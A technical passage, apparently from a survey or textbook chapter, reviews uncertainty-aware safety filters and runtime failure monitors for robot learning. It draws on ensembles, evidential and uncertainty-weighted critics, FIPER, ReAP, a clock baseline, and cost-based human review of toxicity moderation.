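In one example, the target speed is 1.6 metres per second, c is 10, and the ensemble is the earlier one of five members with scores from 4 to 12. Using only their mean score gives a collision probability of 0.0003, so the robot moves at almost full speed. Setting λ to 3 raises the probability to 0.62 and lowers the best speed to 0.22 metres per second, at which an impact has about 2% of the energy it would have at the target speed. The robot slows down without a separate fallback policy, and speeds up again as new data bring the members' scores closer together.

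In simulation, a quadrotor had to fly forward past a pillar at 0.5 metres per second. Each setting was run five times, with 20 rounds of 20 flights per run. At every step, the planner compared 190 straight paths at different angles and speeds and started the one it scored best. After each round, the networks trained on all the data collected so far. With a λ of 0, the quadrotor came close to the target speed but collided at high speed during training. Raising λ made collisions rarer and slower but delayed learning, and at high values the quadrotor never reached its best performance.

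Any penalty on speed makes crashes gentler, so Kahn and colleagues tested whether the uncertainty estimate mattered by replacing the standard deviation with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made training no safer and the final flights worse. A constant of 100 made training much safer but severely reduced task performance, because it pushed the collision probability close to 1 everywhere. Raising the weight c without an uncertainty estimate didn't reduce collisions, probably because an overconfident predictor returns a probability near zero in unfamiliar places, and a larger weight hardly changes that.

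The real quadrotor had to fly around one obstacle at 1.6 metres per second. Its training began with six flights by a human pilot, two of which ended in crashes, and continued for five rounds. In one series of flights, it first flew slowly past the obstacle but collided when it flew faster, so slow flight had evidently not taught it everything about fast flight. It then learned to pass at high speed.

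With a λ of 2, the quadrotor crashed substantially less often over five repetitions than with a λ of 0, especially at high speed, but it fell short of its best performance. The pilot took over whenever a crash seemed imminent, and each takeover counted as a collision, so the results partly depend on the pilot's judgement.

A one-tenth-scale model car learned from about 15 minutes of driving, with no human demonstrations, and was allowed to crash at full speed. With a λ of 1, it had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second than with a λ of 0, and reached a similar final speed. Both versions completed almost 70% of their final drives without a collision. Each version trained only twice, so the 13% difference could be chance, and the simulation provides stronger evidence.

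Kahn and colleagues give two possible reasons for the real quadrotor's poor final performance. The method doesn't actively search for better strategies, so it can settle on a poor one. The uncertainty estimates may also have been too high, which would have kept the robot "perpetually scared".

*RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) added a speed limit that rises as the ensemble's uncertainty falls. Each member predicts a full distribution of future reward, and the policy maximises the average of the worst outcomes in the pooled distribution. Suppose four members predict a reward of 10 for certain, while the fifth predicts a 50% chance of 10 and a 50% chance of a rollover with a reward of 0. The pooled distribution has a mean of 9, but its worst 10% of outcomes average 0, so the policy avoids the action even though only one member predicts a rollover.

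On a real model car, the method failed twice during training, compared with four times for a standard method, and reached a higher final speed (3.3 versus 2.9 metres per second). The failure counts are too small to prove much. In simulation on flat ground, over five runs, it averaged 69 failures, compared with 287 for the standard method and 122 for a version that ignored epistemic uncertainty. It also learned to drive faster than either of the others. Stachowicz and Levine suspect that frequent crashes use up network capacity and distort the reward estimates, so avoiding them can also improve the final policy.

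Both methods rely on an action that makes mistakes less harmful, such as driving slowly. A robot arm that has to lift an open bag of sweets may have no such action.

### Using the highest of four cost estimates

An agent can also limit the total harm it expects to cause, rather than slow down. Kwon and colleagues give their agent a budget of harmful events, such as stepping on a hazard, for each episode. The agent's weights stay fixed after training, but it can adapt to a new task because its input includes its history of earlier attempts. Their filter, described earlier, makes an action less likely if the highest of four critics' predictions of harm exceeds the remaining budget.

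Using the highest prediction is meant to reduce the chance of underestimating costs. But the four critics' errors are unlikely to be independent, because they learn from the same data and their training target uses the higher estimate of two randomly drawn critics.

Kwon and colleagues used a consistency check to test for underestimation. An action's predicted cost should be at least the cost it immediately causes plus the lowest predicted cost among the candidate actions in the next state. The table compares the mean of the four critics' predictions with the highest of the four. The shortfall is the average amount by which the prediction was too low, and its scale differs between tasks.

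| Task | Check passed, mean | Check passed, highest | Shortfall, mean | Shortfall, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 66.7% | 72.2% | 169 | 67 |
| Point robot | 93.2% | 89.8% | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Car robot | 78.6% | 89.8% | 11.0 | 0.10 |
| Two-legged runner | 72.8% | 70.5% | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Four-legged robot | 88.6% | 89.9% | 1.09 | 0.72 |

Using the highest prediction reduced the shortfall in three tasks and increased it in two. It can increase the shortfall because it also raises the predicted cost of the next state. The check mostly compares the critics' predictions with one another, so it can miss an error they all share.

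In the first three tasks, the agent can't see the goal or the obstacles and must infer their positions from earlier attempts. The goal and obstacles were mostly near the centre of the map during training and mostly near the edge in the tests. In the last two tasks, the robot must run at new target speeds drawn from the same range as in training, which is an easier test.

In the dark room, adding the filter raised the average reward from 0.62 to 0.90 and cut the cost from 1.66 to 0.87. For the four-legged robot, the reward rose from 248 to 324 and the cost fell from 1.34 to 0.34. The point and car robots at first caused more harm with the filter. Their costs later fell by 25% and 20%, but these figures leave out the early attempts. In a separate test over many budgets, the filter lowered their average costs by only 2% and 1%, while their rewards rose by 36% and 10%. Costs exceeded the budget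 mainly when it was close to zero.

The two-legged runner became too cautious. Its cost fell by 81%, but its reward also fell by 39%. Kwon and colleagues suggest that large errors in the agent's learned dynamics model caused this. If so, the effect is indirect, because the filter doesn't use that model to choose actions.

The filter also offsets some of its pessimism by comparing the predicted cost with 1.25 or 1.5 times the remaining budget, depending on the task. With a factor of 1.5 and a remaining budget of 10, an action with a predicted cost of 14 incurs no penalty. The results therefore reflect both a pessimistic estimate and a relaxed limit.

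### Estimating uncertainty with one network

SEVI, the method of Shithil and Liu, avoids the computing time of an ensemble by using an evidential critic, a network that estimates both the risk and its own uncertainty in a single pass. For each state and action it outputs four numbers. One is the predicted safety score m. Another, ν, expresses how many observations the prediction is worth, and α and β describe the noise. The two kinds of uncertainty are then

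aleatoric variance = β / (α − 1)

epistemic variance = β / (ν(α − 1))

With a β of 2 and an α of 3, the aleatoric variance is 1. The epistemic variance is 0.02 if the evidence for the prediction is equivalent to 50 observations (ν = 50), and 2 if it is equivalent to half an observation (ν = 0.5). During training, a penalty of |z − m|(2ν + α), where z is the target score, discourages the network from assigning high evidence to a wrong prediction.

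Kahn and colleagues warned that a network trained to output its own variance learns to estimate noise in the data and may not output high variance on unfamiliar inputs. The evidential critic separates noise from lack of evidence, but ν is still a network output, and training constrains it only near the training examples. Shithil and Liu trained the critic on 10%, 50% and 100% of 200 recordings from a region where a robot arm often fails to plug in a USB connector. Its uncertainty on 50 new recordings fell steadily as the training data increased. This shows that the estimate depends on the amount of data in a region, but doesn't establish that it would be high in every unfamiliar region.

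SEVI hands control to a recovery policy if either the risk or the uncertainty exceeds its threshold. It still runs two critics and uses the higher of their risk estimates and the higher of their uncertainties. The task policy regains control once its proposed actions meet both thresholds. The recovery policy learned from demonstrations in which a person steered the robot away from near failures, since learning by trial would have meant exploring where mistakes do the most damage. There were 200 demonstrations for the real task and 150 for each simulated one.

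Shithil and Liu tested SEVI on two simulated tasks, pulling a block out of a stack and placing a nut on a peg, and on the real USB task. On the real robot, they trained each method in three separate three-hour sessions and tested the final policy 50 times after each session. The table shows the final success rate and the average number of unsafe events during training.

| Filter | Block | Nut | USB (real robot) |
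|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67%, 270 events | 52%, 450 events | 71%, 56 events |
| Ordinary critic, risk only | 75%, 220 events | 61%, 358 events | 68%, 35 events |
| Evidential critic, risk only | 77%, 234 events | 63%, 360 events | 66%, 32 events |
| Evidential critic, risk or uncertainty | 81%, 154 events | 67%, 310 events | 83%, 15 events |

When it used only risk, the evidential critic did no better than the ordinary one. Adding the uncertainty threshold reduced unsafe events and raised the success rate on the real robot by 17 percentage points. But uncertainty could not replace risk: the reported reductions imply that a filter using only uncertainty had about 11% more unsafe events across the three tasks than one using only risk.

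Shithil and Liu tested an ensemble only on prediction. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsafe runs detected and the share of safe runs recognised. SEVI scored higher than the ensemble on all three tasks, in both familiar and changed scenes. On the USB task, SEVI scored 0.84 and the ensemble 0.79 in familiar scenes, and 0.74 and 0.64 in changed ones. SEVI also took 2.6 milliseconds per decision on the real robot, about a third of the ensemble's time.

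Without the uncertainty threshold, however, the evidential critic scored lower than the ensemble in all six comparisons. An ensemble with its own threshold on disagreement might have matched the evidential critic with its threshold. The single evidential network is clearly faster, but these tests don't show that it detects danger better than an ensemble used in the same way.

### What too much caution costs

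If the agent wrongly considers an action safe, it takes the action and corrects its estimate after the failure. But it avoids actions it wrongly considers dangerous, so it collects no new data that would correct those estimates.

Suppose the members give a safe action a mean score of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the filter subtracts two standard deviations. The cautious score is −1, so the filter blocks the action. If n trials would shrink the standard deviation to 1/√(1 + n), four trials would reduce it to 0.45 and raise the cautious score to 0.1, and the filter would then permit the action. But those trials never happen because the filter blocks the action from the start. A filter that subtracts only half a standard deviation starts with a score of 0.5 and permits the action immediately.

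Disagreement among the classifiers is most likely to block actions near the boundary of the unsafe set, because their mean scores are close to zero and even a small disagreement is enough. These actions are also the examples from which the classifiers would learn where the boundary is.

*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) reports such a case in simulation. The learner could send aircraft on a mission or stand down, and each rule violation stopped exploration in that scenario for about 20 missions. One scenario had an acceptable plan, but two of three training runs failed to find it. The learner sent aircraft on only 58 of 1,200 missions in one of these runs, with 55 violations, and on 64 in the other, with 54 violations. It never collected the 59 trials without a violation that would have shown a plan to be acceptable. A plan that fails 5% of the time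 has slightly less than a 5% chance of passing 59 trials in a row.

In the third run, the learner happened to find the acceptable plan during early exploration. It sent aircraft on 301 missions, with 46 violations, and then on 397 of 400 further missions, with no violations. A learner without the restriction also found acceptable plans, but only after a phase in which about two thirds of its training missions broke the rules. The restriction prevented many violations, but it also made success depend on chance in the first few trials.

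Some methods deliberately overestimate the probability of failure. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) adds a term to the critic's loss that raises the estimate for actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for recorded ones. This can make the policy harder to train, because the policy improves by following the critic's gradient. If the critic rates almost everything as dangerous, the gradient no longer shows which actions are safer. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* describes a similar problem, in which heavy penalties for early violations can trap an agent in a poor strategy.

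Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, apply this pessimism mainly where the critic is uncertain. They use one critic, not an ensemble. Let g be the gradient of its output with respect to its own weights for a given state and action, and gᵢ the same gradient for example i in the current batch of data. The uncertainty is

u = gᵀ(Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ + δI)⁻¹g

where δ is a small constant and I is the identity matrix. A high u means that the prediction depends on weights the batch does little to determine. Suppose the critic had only one weight, δ were 1, and the batch contained 99 examples with a gradient of 1. A further example with that gradient would have a u of 1/100. If none of the batch depended on the weight, u would be 1.

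The pessimistic term has a weight of log(1 + u), which is doubled if the predicted cost is above the batch average. In the example, the unfamiliar case gets about 70 times as much pessimism as the familiar one. The table gives average reward and cost per episode on five of the six simulated tasks. All methods performed about equally on the sixth.

| Task | No safety critic | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | Uncertainty-weighted critic |
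|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, reach goal | 8.74, cost 5.36 | 7.54, cost 5.65 | 8.65, cost 5.28 | 8.84, cost 5.05 |
| Car, press button | 6.20, cost 9.50 | 5.12, cost 5.96 | 5.48, cost 5.57 | 6.38, cost 6.01 |
| Car, press button, more hazards | 7.51, cost 10.30 | 2.48, cost 4.04 | 6.45, cost 6.49 | 7.69, cost 6.32 |
| Robot arm | −4.36, cost 8.19 | 1.98, cost 3.18 | −1.53, cost 3.91 | 3.92, cost 3.20 |
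| Two-legged runner | 5.71, cost 21.82 | 3.19, cost 0.32 | 4.13, cost 2.71 | 3.76, cost 0.20 |

The paper's summary reports about 40% fewer safety violations. That figure matches the first button task, where the cost fell from 9.50 for an agent with no safety critic to 6.01 for the new method. The other two critics had slightly lower costs on that task, but the new method earned more reward.

In the harder button task, the ordinary critic cut the cost to 4.04 but lost two thirds of the reward. The uncertainty-weighted critic kept all of the reward at a cost of 6.32. The cost limit in this task appears to be 5, so only the ordinary critic met it, and an engineer who treats the limit as binding would have to accept its low reward.

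Bethell and colleagues also compared the critics' predictions with the true hazards in the goal task. The error in the gradient was 1.95 for the conservative critic, 0.58 for the ordinary one and 0.10 for theirs. This supports the explanation that uniform pessimism distorts the gradient the policy learns from. However, the conservative critic separated safe from unsafe areas more accurately than the other two.

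The method also gives artificial costs to the most uncertain cases, interpolating them from similar cases that the critic predicts with confidence. Without this step, the cost in the harder button task rose from 6.32 to 8.02. But interpolation adds no observations, so a narrow hazard between two familiar safe areas gets a low artificial cost, and the critic's measured uncertainty about it falls even though nobody has tested it.

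### How filtering changes the training data

A filter determines which actions the agent takes, and the outcomes of those actions become the next training data. If engineers retrain the classifiers on these data, the classifiers' current predictions influence their later ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a filter can turn many different proposals into the same safe action, which makes the agent seem to explore while the robot keeps doing the same thing. It recommends recording the difference between each proposed action and the one the robot executed.

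Blocked actions also have no observed outcome, so engineers have to decide how to label them:

- If they label a blocked action as unsafe, the classifiers learn from their own verdicts, and a false alarm confirms itself.
- If they label it as safe because no failure followed, they credit the action with a rescue that the filter performed.
- If they record only the executed action, the labels are correct, but the data contain nothing about the blocked one.

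Kahn and colleagues counted the pilot's takeovers as collisions. The pilot's judgment was at least independent of the predictor, but a pilot who took over too early would still have taught the quadrotor to be too cautious. Shithil and Liu train the task policy only on executed actions. They train their critic before the trials begin, on recordings that include failures, so filtering can't distort its training data. The policy may still drift towards states that those recordings don't cover.

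Retraining can also make a filter too permissive. Suppose the classifiers train on the latest 100,000 steps, which at first include 200 failures. Once the filter has reduced the failure rate to one in 20,000 steps, only five failures remain in the data. The classifiers may then all stop recognizing the same danger, as happened with single agents in the 2016 work on fear models. Their disagreement would fall along with their accuracy, so it would not reveal the error, and the filter would allow unsafe actions until failures returned.

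Ju and colleagues keep their walking robot's unsafe examples in a separate store, which counters this forgetting. They chose this design partly because the frequency of failures changes as the policy improves. But the store can't supply new kinds of failure. Its oldest examples come from a robot that could barely walk, and a robot that runs well may fall in other ways.

To correct excessive caution, an agent needs new data from the actions it avoids. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) reports this problem in SQRL, which uses a safety critic to block risky actions. The untrained critic predicted that most actions would fail, so it rejected most of the safe ones. SQRL therefore computes the critic's training targets as if the policy would act unfiltered from the next step on, although the critic still filters the actions the agent takes.

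Other methods let the agent explore optimistically within limits. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a cautious policy but collects data with a separate one. The exploring policy favours actions with a high plausible reward and uses a low plausible estimate of their cost. If even this estimate exceeds the limit, the policy moves towards lower-cost actions. Kwon and colleagues do the opposite and use the highest estimate. The low estimate allows more risk during training in exchange for information. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Cost-Constrained Optimistic Exploration* also combines optimistic exploration with a bound on cost, but keeps its value estimates conservative.

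Engineers who can choose the starting states, as in a simulator, can collect data near the boundary without waiting for the agent to reach it. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* restarts the filter's training from states near its past failures, choosing states that the filter can probably still correct. It also starts more often from runs with a high reward, because an overcautious filter harms task performance most in those runs.

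## Monitoring a system while it runs

After training, engineers can keep the classifiers running as a monitor of the finished policy. At every step, or whenever the policy proposes new actions, the monitor runs through the same loop:

1. It reads the current state and, in some designs, the proposed action.
2. Each member scores them, and a rule combines the scores into one number.
3. The monitor compares this number with a threshold.
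4. If the number is on the safe side, the policy continues. Otherwise the monitor raises an alarm, and a fallback policy or a person takes over.

A fallback policy reacts within milliseconds but handles only the situations its designers prepared it for. A person can handle more kinds of trouble but needs time to understand what is happening. Suppose a car drives at 20 metres per second towards a wall 100 metres away and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. It would hit the wall in five seconds, but it needs 33.3 metres to stop, so braking has to begin within 3.3 seconds. An alarm raised 100 metres from the wall is early enough for automatic brakes but too late for a passenger who needs four seconds to look up and find the pedal.

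### Measuring alarms

Engineers test a monitor on recorded runs whose outcome they know. The true alarm rate is the share of failed runs in which the monitor raised an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of successful runs in which it did. Warning time is the time from the first alarm to the failure, but only the part before the system enters the unsafe set is useful.

Both rates depend on the threshold. Suppose the lowest safety scores in three failed runs were −2, 0 and 3, and those in four successful runs were −1, 4, 5 and 6. A monitor that stops a run when the score falls below 1 catches two of the three failures and wrongly stops one of the four successes. With a threshold of 3.5, it catches all three failures and still stops only one success. With a threshold of 7, it stops every run.

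The ROC curve plots the true alarm rate against the false alarm rate for all thresholds. The area under the curve is called the AUROC. If each failed run is paired with each successful run, the AUROC here is the share of pairs in which the failed run has the lower safety score. In the example this holds for 10 of 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. The AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would choose, so a monitor with a high AUROC can still do badly at the threshold in use.

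False alarms also add up over a run. If each safe step independently had a 1% chance of triggering a false alarm, 63% of successful 100-step runs would contain at least one. The real figure is lower because successive steps resemble each other, but engineers still have to set the threshold for whole runs rather than single steps, for instance by applying conformal prediction to the worst score in each run.

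### Why most alarms about rare failures are false

Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, tested a monitor on recorded runs of OpenVLA and π0, two policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. The first two rows of the table show the monitor's alarms at one threshold, and the other rows are derived from them.

| | OpenVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs with an alarm | 62 of 75 | 51 of 60 |
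| Successful runs with an alarm | 21 of 75 | 3 of 90 |
| True alarms among all alarms in the test | 75% | 94% |
| True alarms if one run in 1,000 fails | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| False alarms per true alarm if one run in 1,000 fails | 338 | 39 |

Half of the OpenVLA runs and 40% of the π0 runs in this test failed. Suppose a better policy fails only once in 1,000 runs, and the monitor has the same detection and false-alarm rates as it had on π0. In 10,000 runs, ten fail, and the monitor catches 8.5 of them on average. It also raises an alarm in 333 of the 9,990 successful runs, so only about one alarm in 40 signals a real failure.

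The false alarm rate would have to fall from 3.3% to 0.085% for half of the alarms to be true. Engineers would need about 3,500 successful runs in a row without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low.

A monitor can be worth having even if most of its alarms are false. If a needless stop takes a minute and a failure ruins a day's work, 39 stops for each prevented failure are worthwhile. Handing over is worthwhile when the probability of failure times the harm it would cause exceeds the harm caused by the handover, provided that the handover prevents the failure. If a failure is 1,000 times as harmful as a handover, the right threshold is a failure probability of 0.1%. The monitor becomes less useful if people stop taking its alarms seriously.

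### An early test on unseen levels

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, studied whether agents that had encountered a danger in training would avoid it in new environments. After training, each agent had one attempt at each unseen level, with no further learning. Running out of time counted as an acceptable failure, and touching lava as a catastrophe.

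The first levels were five-by-five grids with one lava cell and one goal. In the harder version, the agent uncovered the grid only as it moved. A standard agent, which picks the action it estimates will lead to the most reward, still walked into lava on new grids after training on 1,000 others.

Kenton and colleagues tried several remedies, chiefly an ensemble and a blocking classifier. The ensemble averaged the reward estimates of nine independently trained networks. On one map, an agent following a single network would have stepped into the lava, but an agent following the average avoided it. They trained the blocking classifier on every recorded state and action, labeled by whether a catastrophe immediately followed. If the classifier rated the agent's chosen action as too dangerous, the agent tried its next-best action, and the attempt ended if no action passed.

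The ensemble and the classifier both reduced catastrophes significantly, even after training on few maps. But with more than 100 training maps, agents with the classifier reached the goal less often than agents without it. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the classifier raised too many false alarms, which ended attempts that would have succeeded.

They then turned to CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent must jump over lava to reach a coin. They trained five agents on each of four sets of levels, with 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels, and combined the five by majority vote or by averaging their preferences. On unseen levels, the combined agents fell into the lava about as often as a single agent, except after training on ten levels, when they did slightly better.

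The five agents' estimates of future reward were still useful for predicting a catastrophe. Kenton and colleagues combined the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of these estimates into an alarm score:

U = αμ + βσ

where α and β are fixed weights. They tested it on 1,000 unseen levels. For agents trained on ten levels, a score that included σ predicted a catastrophe in the next step better than μ alone. The spread helped less when the score had to predict ten steps ahead, and less when the agents had trained on more levels. The effect of more levels is what one would expect of epistemic uncertainty.

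Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two games to the delay between an action and its consequences. On the maps, the agent touches lava exactly one step after the wrong move, so blocking that move prevents the catastrophe. In CoinRun, the agent lands in the lava a few steps after it jumps and cannot change course in the air. It enters the unsafe set when it jumps, but a classifier trained on the last action before the catastrophe learns to recognise only the end of the fall.

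The same delay limits the alarm's value. One step before the catastrophe, the agent is already falling, so a person who takes over cannot prevent it. A useful alarm would have to come before the jump, but predictions that far ahead were much less accurate.

### Monitors for learned robot policies

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) introduces FIPER, which monitors diffusion policies and similar robot policies without needing examples of failure. It raises an alarm only if the camera images are unfamiliar and the policy's choice of action is also uncertain.

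To measure unfamiliarity, FIPER uses a network with random, fixed weights that turns the policy's image features into a list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce these numbers on successful runs. Its error is small on images similar to those from the successful runs and tends to grow on unfamiliar ones.

FIPER measures indecision by drawing between 30 and 256 action sequences from the policy for the same image, sorting the positions they lead to into bins, and computing the entropy. If 32 samples fall evenly into two bins, because the robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, the entropy is 1 bit. If every sample falls into its own bin, the entropy is 5 bits. The variance could be equally large in both cases, but only the scattered samples suggest that the policy has no clear course of action.

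Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated and two real tasks, such as sorting blocks and folding a rope into a pretzel. They compared it with four other monitors. The table shows averages over the five tasks, and balanced accuracy is the mean of the two middle columns.

| Monitor | Failures detected | Successes without an alarm | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER | 92% | 65% | 0.78 |
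| logpZO (unfamiliar images) | 55% | 84% | 0.69 |
| STAC (inconsistent successive plans) | 52% | 83% | 0.68 |
| RND-A (unfamiliar actions) | 43% | 80% | 0.62 |
| PCA-kmeans (unfamiliar images) | 99% | 24% | 0.61 |

None of the five is an ensemble of separately trained models. FIPER's action sequences all come from one policy, so their entropy doesn't show whether another policy trained on the same demonstrations would choose different actions. Römer and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two-network measure of unfamiliarity outperformed ensembles, but did not repeat that comparison.

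The threshold used for FIPER's figures treats each time step separately, and it raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs. Römer and colleagues also tried two thresholds calibrated on whole runs, with a target of 1 to 10% false alarms. They gave false alarms in 13% and 16% of successful runs and detected only 59% and 72% of failures. The target holds only for runs like those used in calibration, and most of the test runs had altered objects or starting positions.

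An alarm that sounded whenever either signal exceeded the step-by-step threshold caught every failure, but it also stopped 95% of the successful runs. Römer and colleagues suggest that early warnings may be worth more false alarms for a surgical robot. False alarms are harder to justify in a warehouse, where a misplaced parcel is rarely dangerous and a person has to check every alarm.

ReAP, the monitor from the base-rate example, also learns from failed runs. Its detector scores the current camera image. Its predictor estimates the detector's internal representation after the proposed movements and scores that too. It predicts one step ahead for OpenVLA and ten for other policies. Either score can trigger an alarm. The training label for danger stays at 0 in successful runs. In each failed run, it rises steadily from 0 to 1, because nobody marked when the failures began.

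Liu and colleagues compared ReAP with FIPER, with SAFE classifiers, which use the policy's internal signals, and with measures of action uncertainty such as ACCEL. Each table cell gives the balanced accuracy, followed by a time-weighted version in which an alarm after 40% of a failed run scores 0.6 instead of 1.

| Policy | ReAP | Better of two SAFE classifiers | FIPER | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
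| OpenVLA | 0.770 / 0.701 | 0.687 / 0.622 | 0.808 / 0.559 | – |
| π0 | 0.865 / 0.780 | 0.869 / 0.758 | 0.866 / 0.683 | 0.777 / 0.628 |
| π0.5 | 0.785 / 0.701 | 0.668 / 0.589 | 0.815 / 0.645 | 0.644 / 0.512 |
| Fast-WAM | 0.779 / 0.651 | 0.636 / 0.578 | 0.597 / 0.541 | 0.556 / 0.491 |

ReAP has the best time-weighted accuracy for all four policies. Without the time weighting, FIPER is more accurate for OpenVLA and π0.5, and three methods are nearly tied for π0. ReAP's advantage over FIPER therefore comes mostly from earlier alarms, except with Fast-WAM. No method in the comparison is an ensemble of independently trained classifiers. Liu and colleagues trained ReAP three times to measure chance variation, but they didn't combine the three versions or test whether disagreement among them predicts errors.

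A language model marked the moment when each failed run began to go wrong, so that the timing of the alarms could be compared with it. Among the failures ReAP detected, its first alarm came before that moment by an average of 8% of the run for OpenVLA and 5% for π0. FIPER's alarms came after that moment, by 49% of the run for OpenVLA and 18% for π0. For π0, however, ReAP detected only 47 of the 60 failures, while FIPER detected 51.

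On tasks left out of training, ReAP's balanced accuracy with OpenVLA was 0.68, barely above the best alternatives, which scored 0.65 to 0.66. Liu and colleagues also ran ReAP on a real robot but only recorded its alarms. The tests don't show how many failures a handover would have prevented.

### Early warning or elapsed time

A run usually ends when the robot succeeds, or when time runs out if it fails, so failed runs tend to last longer. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a monitor can gain from this difference alone. In 20 recorded runs, a real robot had to push a chair under a table. The successful runs ended after 12 to 24 steps and the failed ones after 40 to 84. A timer that raises an alarm at step 30, with no sensor input, would classify all 20 runs correctly.

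For any set of runs, the best balanced accuracy a clock can reach is

½(1 + D)

D is the share of successful runs that have ended by a given step minus the share of failed runs that have ended by then, measured at the step where this difference is largest. For the chair, D and the best accuracy are both 1. Li and colleagues calculated the best accuracy for 25 published sets of runs, and it was at least 0.76 in 21 of them.

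Li and colleagues also calibrated a clock by FIPER's method, setting its threshold from successful runs. The last column shows FIPER's accuracy when they counted only runs still under way after a quarter of the maximum time, and only alarms raised by then.

| Task | Clock | FIPER | FIPER at a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
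| Pushing a T-shaped object | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Folding a pretzel | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Pushing a chair | 1.00 | 0.97 | too few runs |

The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of the five tasks. But its alarms came late, and it never significantly beat FIPER on time-weighted accuracy. Time weighting is only a partial safeguard, because a clock set to the best possible step would have beaten FIPER on that measure in two tasks.

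Comparing runs at a fixed step removes the clock's advantage. All runs still under way at that step have lasted equally long, so a clock cannot distinguish them and scores 0.5. On the T-shaped object, FIPER scored only slightly above 0.5. FIPER's time-weighted accuracy also fell by 0.04 on average when Li and colleagues chose its settings on half of the test runs and measured its accuracy on the other half.

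An experiment with 816 new simulated runs isolated the cause. With the same policy, the clock scored 0.500 when all runs lasted equally long and 0.965 when runs stopped at success.

A monitor can legitimately use elapsed time, and an operator may well stop a robot that takes too long, but a timer can do that without cameras or classifiers. Li and colleagues did not audit ReAP, but its accuracy may also depend partly on elapsed time. Its failed runs with OpenVLA and π0 all last 535 frames, and its training labels rise with elapsed time in failed runs. Testing a timer alongside ReAP would show how much of ReAP's accuracy comes from duration.

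Li and colleagues tested an ensemble on 640 simulated runs of fixed length. Five networks predicted the robot's next movement, and the warning signal was the prediction error relative to the networks' estimated noise and their disagreement. Adding this signal to the elapsed time and the robot's motion raised the AUROC for predicting failure by 0.010, half the gain that Li and colleagues had defined in advance as useful. A simple linear model used in place of the ensemble did about as well, with a difference of 0.002 (95% interval −0.002 to 0.006).

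### Disputed cases and costly mistakes

People can review only a few of a system's decisions, so it seems natural to send them the most disputed ones. Yadav (2026) tested this idea in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, using 142,658 online comments. Several people had rated each comment, and the closer the share who called it toxic was to 50%, the more disputed the comment was.

A cheap commercial model answered ten yes-or-no questions about each comment and gave a probability for each answer. Yadav derived two measures of uncertainty from these answers. The main question was whether the comment is toxic, and closeness measures how near the probability for that answer is to 0.5. Spread is the average entropy of the answers to six narrower questions, such as whether the comment contains a threat or an insult. Spread differs from an ensemble's disagreement, which comes from several models answering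 the same question.

The table shows how well each measure identified the quarter of comments that people disputed most, and the cost of moderation when the measure was used to choose which comments went to a reviewer. The cost is averaged over all possible numbers of reviewed comments, and lower is better.

| Measure | Finding disputed comments (AUROC) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | 0.457 | 0.504 |
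| Spread | 0.750 | 0.542 |
| Random choice | 0.5 | 0.546 |

Spread was much better at finding disputed comments, yet using it to choose comments for review saved almost nothing compared with choosing at random. The reason lies in the costs. Yadav set the cost of leaving a toxic comment up at 5, of removing a harmless one at 1, and of a review at 0.5. If a share p of raters call a comment toxic, leaving it up has an expected cost of 5p and removing it one of 1 − p:

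| Raters who call it toxic | Leave up | Remove | Saved by a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.10 | 0.98 | nothing |
| 17% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 0.50 | nothing |
| 90% | 4.50 | 0.10 | nothing |

At 50%, the system can remove the comment, which costs no more than a review. A review saves the most at 17%, where leaving the comment and removing it cost the same.

Choosing the comments closest to 0.5 did better partly by luck. The model overestimated toxicity, so when it returned 0.5, only about 24% of raters on average called the comment toxic, which is near the point where reviews reduce expected loss the most. After Yadav corrected the probabilities, reviewing the comments closest to 0.5 was worse than choosing at random (0.554). Yadav recommends correcting the probabilities first, then reviewing the comments for which even the better automatic action has a high expected loss.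 This rule scored 0.505, level with choosing by closeness before the correction, and doesn't depend on the model's overestimates.

The result held for most other weightings of the two errors. Closeness did better than spread in 12 of 15 combinations, and spread did better only when a missed toxic comment was weighted just twice as heavily as a wrong removal. Spread's success at finding disputed comments held less widely. On 7,599 comments from a hate-speech dataset, it found them no better than chance (0.52), and for three specialised toxicity classifiers it did worse than the classifiers' own confidence. The calculation also treats the reviewer's verdict as final, although a comment that splits raters evenly may have no correct answer.

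Sending the most disputed cases to human reviewers makes sense if their job is to settle a question of values, such as whether satire goes too far. If their job is to prevent serious mistakes, they should get the cases with the highest expected loss. Suppose stopping a robot counts as a loss of 1. In one state, the members' failure probabilities range from 0.2 to 0.8 and average 0.5, but a failure would only mean dropping an empty box, a loss of 1. The expected loss from continuing is 0.5, so the robot should continue. In another state, all members estimate 0.05, but a failure would injure someone, a loss of 1,000. The expected loss is 50, so the robot should stop. A monitor that called a person only when the members disagreed would interrupt the robot in the first state and let it continue in the second.

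## When all members agree and are wrong

An expected-loss rule depends on accurate failure probabilities. If every member outputs a failure probability of 5% when the true figure is 60%, the average is wrong, the spread is small, and no way of combining the scores can correct the error.

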